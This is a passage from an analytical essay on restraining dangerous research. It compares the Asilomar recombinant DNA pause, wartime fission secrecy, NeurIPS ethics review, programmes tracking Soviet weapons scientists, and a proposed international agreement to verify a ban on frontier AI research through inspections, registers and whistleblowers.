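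The statement let most research resume, with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), sets out four levels of precaution. At the lowest, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on leaving. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria and viruses that would multiply poorly if they escaped. Some experiments remained off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous disease-causing organisms.

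An NIH committee immediately adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. In July 1976, within two years of the researchers' request to their colleagues, the NIH issued full guidelines and made following them a condition of public funding. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, for example, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

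### Why biologists kept to the pause

According to the National Library of Medicine, biologists universally observed the pause. This is difficult to check because nobody inspected laboratories for compliance. The Asilomar organisers did draft a section on monitoring for the rules that would follow the pause, but participants did not discuss it at the conference, and the organisers moved the subject to an appendix of their report.

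The best evidence comes from what researchers announced and published. A month after the letter appeared, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent out hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum in which he pledged to stop building new bacterial plasmids, work he had already begun. Publication would also have exposed breaches, because a biologist who made a discovery through a forbidden experiment could claim credit for it only by describing the experiment. A major breach would therefore probably have become known, but a small experiment that failed could have gone unnoticed.

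Researchers in the same community did not always keep their agreements. In the early 1970s, an NIH committee approved a plan to share certain virus cultures with outside researchers who signed a memorandum of understanding, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them did not comply with it. The 1974 pause was probably easier to keep because it was public and lasted only seven months.

The field's small size also helped. About 50 molecular biologists from 12 countries attended a 1972 workshop on the enzymes that cut DNA, so many of the people able to do the forbidden experiments knew one another. Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had done some of the first gene-splicing experiments, both signed the letter. Anyone who ignored it would soon have to face colleagues whose methods they were using. But these colleagues were also fierce rivals. In 1971 Watson told Andrew Lewis, a young NIH scientist,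 the ways he could force Lewis to hand over virus samples that Lewis considered hazardous.

A shared funder mattered more after the pause than during it. The NIH paid for most recombinant DNA projects in the United States and could withhold money from anyone who broke the 1976 guidelines, whereas ignoring the Berg letter carried no penalty. Commercial pressure was low during the pause because, as Berg and colleagues observed in their summary, the technique had no practical application yet. Fredrickson's list of participants includes only a handful of people from companies, including Merck and General Electric. Waiting set most of the biologists who did it back by a few months, and their rivals were delayed too.

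### Objections to Asilomar

Historians still argue about whether other fields should copy Asilomar. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls the meeting "near-mythic" and sees its legacy as the model of scientists governing themselves rather than the particular rules. Objections to that model began at the meeting. Science for the People, an activist group, sent an open letter, whose signers included molecular biologists, demanding that the pause continue until the public had a say in the decision. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

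Four of the five subjects on the programme were biological, and the fifth combined ethics and law. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted that there were no ecologists with a global point of view. Their absence weakened the science as well as the public's representation, because the danger depended partly on whether altered bacteria could survive outside a laboratory. The organisers conceded in their summary that molecular biologists generally do not study that question.

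A broader meeting than the one at Asilomar might not have reached agreement in three and a half days, but the agreement did not end the dispute. Fredrickson describes about five years of hearings, town meetings and proposed laws that followed, though Congress never passed any of the bills.

The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, and researchers had better reasons for loosening them than the public's loss of interest. The Asilomar organisers had written that standards should be strictest at the beginning and change with new evidence. In 1977, participants at a conference in Falmouth dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* might turn into a dangerous gut bacterium. Berg (1995) later wrote that scientists had carried out millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. He was defending a field he had helped to create,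 but a serious outbreak would have been hard to hide. Because the evidence was reassuring, this case does not show whether researchers would have tightened the rules against their own interests.

### The physicists who tried to keep fission secret

Physicists had tried a different kind of restraint in 1939, but it failed because the leader of one research group refused to take part. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb if physicists published their findings on fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei. Fission can sustain a chain reaction only if each split releases enough neutrons to cause another. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, only two groups were then doing the crucial experiments on these neutrons, at Columbia University and in Paris. Szilard and his friends persuaded the Columbia group to withhold its papers and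 won support from other physicists in America and Britain. In April, Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, refused. He disliked secrecy in principle, doubted that everyone would keep the pact, and feared losing credit and research money to anyone who broke it. The Columbia group then published too. The French results prompted scientists in Germany to alert their government to uranium's potential. Publication continued for about another year, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's account of the bomb project. In June 1940, with German troops overrunning France, Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send fission papers to his committee before printing them, and within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission.

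Secrecy is unusually fragile because a single publication can inform everyone. The risk grows with the number of participants, as it does in a secret project. In 1939 only two groups held crucial results, so the odds of keeping them secret were about as good as they could be. The pact still failed because Joliot had no assurance that others would keep it. A pause on risky experiments is less fragile, since each laboratory that takes part removes some of the danger even if another refuses.

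Breit succeeded partly because he needed only a few editors to agree, not every physicist. It was also wartime, and scientists in Britain, France and Germany had already stopped publishing on fission. The secrecy may have mattered even though it came late. In early 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a nuclear reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to keep the measurement secret. German scientists later concluded, wrongly, that carbon would not work. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it.

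### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Like Breit's editors, NeurIPS, the AI conference whose authors often serve as a sample of the field's elite, has the power to decide which papers to accept. In 2020 it began to require every submission to include a section on the work's possible good and bad effects on society, which did not count towards the page limit. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) reports that NeurIPS gave little official guidance on how to write the section, apart from advice for researchers doing theoretical work who could foresee no effect on society.

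Reviewers checked whether authors had dealt with the subject adequately but could not reject a paper for its impact statement alone. In a separate process for ethical problems, reviewers could flag a paper, which went to a pool of ethics advisers if its technical reviews were strong. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 papers reached the advisers that year. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets.

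Ethics review therefore changed the outcome for 11 of the 13 papers, but 13 is a tiny number for a conference that receives thousands of submissions. It also leaves out some papers that raised concerns, because a flagged paper with weak technical reviews would not have reached the advisers.

Researchers soon studied how authors had complied. An early analysis looked at the statements in 35 papers released before the conference proceedings. These papers may differ from the rest, since their authors chose to release them early. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) presents a dataset of the impact statements from all the papers at NeurIPS 2020. Authors tended to write more about benefits than harms, and many discussed familiar subjects such as privacy, fairness and safety.

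This is unsurprising, because the requirement asked authors to judge their own work while they were trying to persuade reviewers of its value. Authors were also confused about how reviewers would assess the statements and wanted examples to follow. The dataset's compilers warn that a first year with so little guidance cannot show what the requirement might achieve. The statements also cannot show whether anyone abandoned a project because of the requirement, since an abandoned project produces no paper.

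Abuhamad (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed researchers about writing the statements. She worked at Element AI, which produced the talent counts of 2018 and 2019, and argued that researchers were a "critical mass to mobilize", though not the only people responsible for the ethics of technology. Mobilising them is harder at NeurIPS than it was at Asilomar, where Berg could choose his guests. NeurIPS had more than 25,000 authors in 2025 and has to rely on forms and review procedures.

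### The rules now in force

Authors now complete a checklist when they submit a paper. The checklist draws on the Code of Ethics that NeurIPS adopted in April 2023, and the 2026 rules for the main track include it. A paper that raises concerns in the technical review then gets an ethics review. Ethics reviewers look for risks in eight areas, including research on people, data privacy, discrimination, security and surveillance, according to NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024).

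None of the eight areas covers the general aim of making AI systems more capable. A paper explaining how to make a model useful for cyberattacks might attract an ethics review on security grounds, but a paper describing how to make training twice as efficient probably would not, even if it did far more to advance frontier models.

The procedure is also discreet. In its 2026 call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that it will not publicly label flagged papers and that the reviewers will remain anonymous to the authors. Researchers may publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. Keeping the flags private protects people from suspicion over a paper that may turn out to be harmless, but outsiders cannot count the flagged papers and have to rely on totals from the organisers, such as the 13 papers of 2020.

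NeurIPS can add a rule quickly. For 2026, its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, requires authors to write the text substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. But NeurIPS introduced this rule to protect peer review, and the rule restricts only how people write papers, not the research behind them.

### Whom a funder or a conference can reach

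A funder has more power over researchers than a conference does. Losing an NIH grant could end a project, whereas researchers can send a rejected paper to another conference or put it online. A funder can also act before the work begins. NeurIPS receives a paper only after the research is done, so rejecting one that describes a dangerous method can at most slow the method's spread, not prevent its discovery.

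Neither set of rules does much to constrain a company that pays for its own research and does not publish it. The NeurIPS code applies to people who submit papers and to the conference's own committees. In the invented laboratory from the first section, only 40 of the 120 researchers are named on papers. If NeurIPS refused every paper on a forbidden subject, the managers could assign that subject to the other 80 researchers without the conference knowing.

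Funders have even less leverage over frontier companies, because no research grant could cover their computing bills. DeepSeek publishes far more than most of its competitors, but it doesn't need a conference's approval to release its model reports.

NeurIPS still has some leverage over these companies because they recruit from among its authors. It could in principle refuse papers or sponsorship from a company that broke an agreed rule. Young researchers who hoped to keep publishing might then hesitate to work there. But a boycott would also punish employees who had nothing to do with the forbidden work, and it would give the company another reason to publish less. If it did, outsiders would lose the kind of evidence that helped biologists trust one another in 1974.

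Recombinant DNA offers one hopeful precedent for rules that start as conditions on grants and spread to companies. Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that the NIH guidelines governed private as well as public use of the technique. But the biologists wrote their rules before the technique had earned anyone much money, while the largest frontier AI companies already take in billions of dollars a year. To bind such a company, a gatekeeper would have to control something the company cannot do without, such as advanced chips or legal permission to sell its models.

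## How states have kept track of weapons scientists and AI researchers

Governments can track researchers in ways that a conference or a grant committee cannot, because they control borders, visas and exports. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States and its allies kept track of its weapons scientists mainly by paying them to do civilian research. In return, they learned the scientists' names and something about their work.

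### Grants for Soviet weapons scientists

The Soviet Union ran several hundred institutes that worked on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. After 1991 many of their scientists lost their government work or took large pay cuts, and Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge to terrorists or to countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the biological institute at Obolensk, wrote in a memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

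In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed an agreement to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. The Russian parliament refused to consider the agreement, so the Center did not open until March 1994 (Alessi and Lehman, *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, 1998). A sister centre in Kyiv began funding projects in 1995.

Because of the delay, the Center missed the years when state funding for Russian science fell most steeply. Funding dropped by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2004 lecture. Directors at some institutes later said that about half of their staff had left within two years of the Soviet collapse, though most who left were junior scientists, technicians and support staff.

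*Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the fullest description of the Center's procedures. Scientists proposed a civilian project, such as a cancer drug or a way to clean up pollution, and named everyone who would work on it. Their own government had to approve the proposal and certify which participants were senior weapons scientists. American officials and outside experts then checked that the research was sound and had only peaceful uses, and they recommended against projects in which fewer than half of the scientists had senior weapons experience. They rejected a rocket for launching several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads.

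The Center paid participants through their personal bank accounts. A senior scientist received $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, at a time when the average Russian worker earned about $4. In return, participants filled in timesheets and their institutes sent in quarterly reports. The Center's staff spent at least one day at the institute during each project, interviewing scientists in confidence, comparing timesheets with the accounts and looking at the results of experiments. The US Defense Department carried out another 84 audits in 1999 and 2000. The worst violation that officials at the Kyiv centre could recall was by a scientist who claimed pay for time he spent in hospital and then returned the money.

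### How many scientists the grants reached

Officials at the two centres estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists had worked at the institutes when the Soviet Union collapsed. By the end of 2000, projects with American funding had employed about 9,700 of them, and projects from all funders about 21,000. The programme had therefore reached between 28% and 70% of the people it was meant for. The State Department told the auditors that anecdotal evidence suggested about half.

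Alessi and Lehman also give a figure of 21,000, but theirs is for 1998 and covers scientists and engineers of every rank on the Moscow Center's projects. Later totals are broader still. The Center's own *Fact Sheet* claims more than 80,000 experts over almost 30 years. That exceeds even the highest estimate of the original target group, so many of those people can't have been senior Soviet weapons scientists.

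Few of the participants worked on the projects full-time, which the centres defined as 220 days a year.

| Days on US-funded projects in 2000 | Senior scientists |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 3,156 |
| 51 to 100 | 1,773 |
| 101 to 150 | 961 |
| 151 to 200 | 447 |
| 200 or more | 207 |

If each scientist worked about the middle number of days in their band, these 6,544 people did the work of about 2,100 full-time staff. On average, the American grants paid for less than a third of a scientist's working year.

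### What the monitors could not see

The project agreements gave monitors no right to ask what scientists did for the rest of the year. They also allowed scientists to continue other research for their institutes, which in Russia included research on nuclear weapons. The institutes received 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, which gave them time to hide any problems.

The Russian government also had a say in which scientists the Center could reach. Four biological weapons institutes under the Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal, so the Americans had no access to their scientists through the Center. The State Department could not independently verify that the scientists who did take part had worked on weapons.

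A similar programme at the US Department of Energy had the same problem. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payments to 6,453 participants and found that 54% had never claimed any weapons experience and that 972 were 21 or younger when the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia refused to provide résumés for scientists on projects paid through the Moscow Center.

The lists of names also went out of date quickly. One Ukrainian project listed 18 people in its proposal and eventually paid 24, only five of whom were on the original list. Another listed 27 and paid 152. The Energy Department did not always know who these people were, even though it was paying them.

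Scientists can pass on what they know without emigrating, so even a complete list of those who stayed at home would not have covered all of the danger. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe "brain drain through training", in which foreign students learn weapons-related skills at universities in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

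### Whether the grants changed anyone's mind

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber examined whether Western grants made scientists less willing to work for hostile governments. They surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes, and about a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. According to the Wilson Center, the share was 12% among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25% among the others.

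With about 300 people in each group, chance alone is unlikely to explain a 13-percentage-point gap. But scientists who won Western grants may already have had better prospects or closer ties to the West. The researchers' conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that grants from Russian funders made no difference. Contact with foreign colleagues may have mattered more than the money, or the two kinds of grant may have gone to different kinds of people.

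The survey has other weaknesses. The Center's own programme paid for it, and Ball's employer, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, helped run the Energy Department's scheme. Russia's nuclear ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people Western governments worried about most. It also measured what people said they would consider, which may differ from what they would do.

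Even if the grants halved the share of willing scientists, 12% of 21,000 is still about 2,500 people, far more than a hostile state would need. Very little is known about how many went to such states. A Pentagon adviser told Issues in Science and Technology that about 300 former Soviet biological weapons scientists had moved to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. GAO (2001) testified to Congress that the American programmes had difficulty proving that they prevented the spread of weapons knowledge.

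The grants probably helped, since they gave thousands of underpaid experts a reason to stay, but the case for them depends more on common sense than on measurement. Alessi and Lehman similarly called the Center a "safety valve" that could not guarantee success.

The arrangement ended once Russia no longer wanted the money. President Dmitry Medvedev announced in 2010 that Russia would leave the Center. Schweitzer (2012), the Center's first director, reported that Russian officials considered its mission complete and no longer wanted foreign programmes involved in their security establishment. Russia withdrew in 2015, and the Center moved to Kazakhstan.

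Grants would give a government much less influence over AI researchers. All funders together put $328.5 million into projects at the two centres between 1994 and March 2001. Four of the $100 million-plus pay packages that Meta offered in 2025 would exceed that total, before adjusting for inflation.

### China's travel list

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms. In 2026 it extended these limits to leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report published by The Straits Times in May. Founders, researchers and executives are among those who now need official approval before going abroad. Previously, some private-sector engineers only had to report their trips. In 2025 the authorities had advised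 leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States but had not forbidden them to go.

Officials choose people for the list by how important they seem to the country, regardless of rank or employer. The list could in principle include an engineer who knows how to rescue a failing training run and leave out her better-known boss. Its size and the agency that keeps it are unknown. Both the May report and a later one relied on unnamed sources, and China's industry ministry did not respond to questions.

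By late September, some spouses and children of AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. The government planned to add more people. The requirement makes it harder for a whole family to leave quietly, and it may pressure the researcher to return from an approved trip.

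Separate rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 allow exit bans on citizens whom the authorities consider a danger to China's "industrial or technological security", AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports. The rules could affect people who are not on the list of AI staff. Chinese authorities had already barred two founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving the country while they investigated its sale to Meta.

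Neither Bloomberg report measures how well the restrictions work. China was already keeping more of its NeurIPS authors before the approval rule for private companies, so the rule cannot explain that trend. The rule could even encourage some people to leave, because a young engineer who hopes to work abroad now has a reason to go before she becomes important enough to need permission.

### American visas and the deemed-export rule

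The United States restricts what foreign researchers may learn there and sometimes bars them from entering. In May 2020 President Trump issued Proclamation 10043, which barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that supported China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. The State Department decided whom the proclamation covered, and announced that September that it had revoked more than 1,000 visas. That number covers every field of research and does not show how many of these people would have passed anything useful to the Chinese military. In its study of NeurIPS authors, the Carnegie Endowment suggests that tighter visa rules may also have helped China keep researchers.

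The U.S. deemed-export rule covers foreigners already in the country, except permanent residents. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (Gamalski 2025, *Understanding U.S. Deemed Export Rules*). If the technology needs a licence for export to China, for example, an American company may need one before showing it to a Chinese engineer in its own office.

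Employers are mainly responsible for identifying the people covered. They must know their employees' nationalities, decide which of their technologies are on the government's control lists, and apply for licences where necessary. The number of licence applications would be a poor measure of the rule's effect, because it leaves out the times an engineer explained a controlled method to a colleague without asking anyone.

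The rule applies only to technology that the government has chosen to control, and what it controls in AI has changed. In February 2025 Gamalski listed AI models among the controlled technologies. A new regulation then removed the control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced models from 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government had already said that it would not enforce the larger set of rules that included this control.

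The same regulation tightened controls on hardware by requiring companies to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to firms headquartered in China. Controls on chips do not require the government to know who the researchers are, but they cannot stop a researcher from taking a training method to a new employer.

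### Whether to register AI researchers

China's travel list is the closest known equivalent to a state register of AI researchers, but it is secret and covers only people whom officials consider especially valuable. A general register would cover everyone who met a published definition. A licensing requirement would also make it illegal to do the work without permission. The inspections proposed in the *International Agreement* would require some kind of register.

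One argument for a register is accountability. If a company trained a dangerous model, investigators would know whom to question, including people who had since resigned. Another is early warning. If 20 specialists in training large models left three companies within a few months and joined the same unknown firm, each company would see only a handful of resignations, but an office with all the records could see that someone might be starting a secret project.

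Running such an office need not cost much. The Moscow and Kyiv centres expected to spend about $6.3 million on operations in 2001, or less than $1,000 for each senior scientist who worked on an American-funded project in 2000. Even at ten times that cost per person, following the roughly 10,000 technical staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would cost less than $100 million a year. Keeping the register up to date would be harder. Anthropic has hired so quickly that a register it updated once a year would be missing many of its staff.

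The objections to a licence are stronger than those to a register. An official who can refuse a licence can also punish a critic or discourage an unpopular line of research. University researchers would be especially vulnerable, since many change subjects often and have no legal department to help them. A government might also achieve most of the same results by licensing the companies or their largest training runs instead.

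Both systems could lead to discrimination by nationality. The deemed-export rule already requires employers to treat employees differently by citizenship, and a central register that recorded citizenship would make it easier for officials to do the same. A Chinese researcher in California could come under suspicion in the United States and, if she went home, need permission to leave China again. A register could leave out nationality, but security agencies would probably want it included.

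Researchers might also move to a country without a register. This risk is hard to judge from the Soviet case, because the scientists there were paid to be on the list. Most of the Russian scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey approved of limits on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. AI researchers might be less willing to accept such limits on themselves, since most of them do not think of their work as weapons research.

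A register of frontier AI researchers could also help the foreign intelligence services it was meant to guard against. If they stole it, the researchers' names, specialities and employers would show them whom to approach. By 2007 the US Energy Department believed that the danger of a mass migration of weapons scientists had passed, but it still worried about "targeted recruitment" of individuals. Governments could reduce the danger from theft by leaving the names with the companies and requiring them to report only unusual departures, although no company could then see that its former employees had gathered somewhere else.

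## A proposal to monitor AI researchers under an international agreement

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would ban some AI research and monitor the people able to do it. MIRI argues that artificial superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Most of the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, deals with computer chips. Governments would ban the largest training runs and inspect every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

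The drafters added limits on research because better algorithms would gradually make limits on chips ineffective. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model would need 243 times less computing, and the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to less than a tenth of one to have the same effect. Judging by the comparison in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, most home computers are more powerful than that. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the computing required about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

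### What the agreement would forbid

The draft would restrict four kinds of research: better ways to train general-purpose models, training methods that work outside monitored facilities, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient chips. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. An international technical body would divide restricted research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

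*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, the June 2026 paper by Aaron Scher, one of the four drafters, defines high-risk researchers and examines how inspectors could enforce such a ban. Scher uses "restricted research" only for research that would be banned, and he leaves open exactly which research that should include.

The boundary of prohibited research is hard to draw because the draft covers methods that would "significantly" increase a model's capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing it needs, but doesn't quantify either term. A hospital researcher who finds a way to train a scan-reading model on half the usual data may have done prohibited research by accident if the method also works for language models. Safety researchers would face the same problem, since their work often overlaps with capabilities research.

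Under the proposal, a permanent office would interpret the rules, answer researchers' questions and change the definitions as the field develops. Each country would also set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. Scher adds that researchers in sensitive areas could register their plans in advance, although he admits that it is hard to predict what a project will lead to. These arrangements would help researchers who ask first, but they would also give a few officials great power over the field. Honest researchers working close to the limits of what is allowed would still look suspicious to an inspector.

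### From hundreds of people to tens of millions

How many people the inspectors would have to follow depends on which group the agreement covers. The *International Agreement* gives five estimates.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief and one interview |
| Technical staff of the leading companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists, with an allowance for missing companies |
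| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | None given |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Headcounts of ten companies |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Website users, online students and software developers |

The proposal concludes that there are few enough top researchers for governments to track what a significant share of them are doing. This cautious claim is reasonable for the first two groups, even though the leading companies now exceed the figure of 5,000.

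The hardware figure greatly overstates how many people would need monitoring. Samsung and Huawei account for more than half of it, and both employ many people who make phones and other products unrelated to AI chips. The drafters think that only a few thousand hardware researchers may be crucial. They suggest that monitoring the companies would be cheaper than monitoring individuals, because a small group could hardly build its own chip factory.

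For software researchers, the draft proposes three kinds of monitoring. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in related fields. Inspectors would keep track of where those people were employed, much as the Moscow centre did with some Soviet weapons scientists. Auditors would work inside selected organisations. Under an earlier version on the website If Anyone Builds It, officials would also have monitored researchers' "whereabouts". The November 2025 draft covers only employment status, which is less intrusive, but an inspector would learn little from it about what someone does at work.

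### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher considers three kinds of possible violators: a secret government project, an established company that generally obeys the law, and academics or small groups who might continue their research out of conviction. A measure that works against one may be useless against another. For example, an auditor can work in OpenAI's offices but cannot visit a laboratory nobody knows about. Scher therefore lists 28 measures in four groups.

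Eight of the measures are meant to expose or deter secret projects. He ranks whistleblowers first, followed by ordinary intelligence gathering. The eight also include interviews, searches under international warrants and sting operations. He ranks lie detectors near the bottom because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening people.

Another twelve measures apply to organisations with the skills and resources to do restricted research. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring, though they could keep offering their existing models. AI software could read their code and alert a human inspector only when it found something suspicious. Auditors could work on site full-time, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Several employees from different divisions could also regularly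 sign statements that no restricted research was taking place. Scher thinks these statements would be cheap but would not stop a highly competent violator.

Five more measures concern the use of chips. Under one, inspectors would examine the code for training runs on large, monitored clusters and look for methods unknown before the ban. Such a method would probably mean that someone had done restricted research. This check could reveal a violation without a list of researchers, but only if the violators used their discovery on a monitored cluster. The remaining three try to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from being developed or spreading.

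*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. It recommends holding interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety. The draft agreement, however, would let a researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This might protect the researcher from bullying by foreign officials, but a researcher would be unlikely to report a secret government project in front of that government.

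Scher expects a ban by itself to prevent much frontier research, since most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw. He guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. If 5,000 people had been doing this research full-time, the remaining effort would equal the work of 50 to 500. The upper end of that range might be enough to get close to the frontier, as DeepSeek did with about 270 researchers and engineers. Violators scattered across many small groups would achieve much less than one well-equipped company, but a government could bring its own violators together.

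Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because their owners could use them to test ideas and to run AI systems that do research. He also warns that governments could misuse some of the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate science.

### How often a suspicion would be correct

As in the search for researchers among consultants, false alarms would outnumber correct flags if violators were rare. Suppose that 10 people in a group of 5,000 are doing restricted research, and that inspectors have a method that flags 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. They would flag 9 of the 10 violators and about 50 of the other 4,990 people, so only 9 of about 59 flags, or about 15%, would be correct.

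In general, if a group of *N* people contains *v* violators, and the method flags a share *d* of violators and a share *f* of the others, the share of correct flags is

*d* × *v* ÷ (*d* × *v* + *f* × (*N* − *v*)).

The same 10 violators would be much harder to pick out of a larger group.

| People screened | Violators flagged | Innocent people flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
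| 70,000 | 9 | About 700 | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% |

Both error rates are probably too low. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), nuclear inspectors aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. But they can weigh uranium and compare the result with the records. Nobody has measured how well an interview or an employment record reveals forbidden work on algorithms.

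An inspectorate could probably handle 700 suspicions a year. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Ten thousand suspicions a year would overwhelm an agency the size of the IAEA. Few suspicions could lead to a surprise inspection, because the draft agreement allows at most 20 such inspections a year in each country.

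If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, inspectors screening 70,000 people could narrow their suspects to about 8 violators and 7 innocent people. But real checks would share many of their mistakes. A researcher whose lawful work resembles restricted research might arouse suspicion in both the code review and the interview.

The results also depend on the number of violators, which nobody would know. With 100 violators among 5,000 people, about 65% of flags would be correct. If there were no violators, the inspectors would still flag 50 innocent people. The method would be least reliable when researchers were obeying the ban. This is a good reason to treat a flag only as grounds for a closer look, and to start from specific evidence, such as a tip from a colleague, rather than screening everyone.

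How many false accusations to accept is a political decision. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares AI monitoring with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake. No seismologist had calculated that three or seven inspections would be enough, and each government had decided how much doubt it could accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

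### Whether someone would report a secret project

The draft agreement relies on insiders to report violations that inspectors can't see. Governments would have to protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith, including contractors, suppliers and officials, and protect their families too. Secrecy clauses in employment contracts would not apply to such reports. Whistleblowers could stay anonymous, and other countries would offer them and their families asylum.

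Insiders need this protection because, as *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) points out, they are often the first to notice a danger and frequently suffer retaliation for reporting it. Financial rewards could also encourage them to report. Scher cites the American financial regulator's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft is more cautious about rewards, since a government may regard them as payments to its citizens for betraying their country.

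If each participant independently has a 1% chance of reporting a project, then by the formula in the first section, a project with 100 people has about a 37% chance of staying unreported, and one with 500 people has about a 0.7% chance.

This calculation's weakness is its assumption that people act independently. The people in a secret project work under the same security rules, face the same threats, and may all believe that a rival country is cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a government might block whistleblowers' messages as well as punish the senders. If the blocking succeeded, hiring another hundred people would not make exposure more likely.

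The number of participants matters much less when one decision by their employer can prevent all of them from reporting. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a government has made reporting impossible, and that otherwise each participant has a 2% chance of reporting. The average chance per person is 1%, but a project of 500 people has about a 50% chance of staying unreported, compared with 0.7% if each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting. Even if the chance of such tight security were only 10%, the project would stay secret at least 10% of the time.

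The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how misleading the simple formula can be. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and the formula would give it practically no chance of staying secret. Yet most of the public learned of it only when the United States bombed Hiroshima. The Soviet Union found out earlier through informants inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Discovery by a rival government might be enough under the proposed agreement, because China and the United States would each run intelligence operations to check on the other.

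Good inspection procedures could make it harder to silence every employee. For example, if inspectors met each employee in private for the same length of time, a manager could not identify a whistleblower by the length of the meeting. This would help at declared organisations but not at a laboratory that inspectors did not know about.

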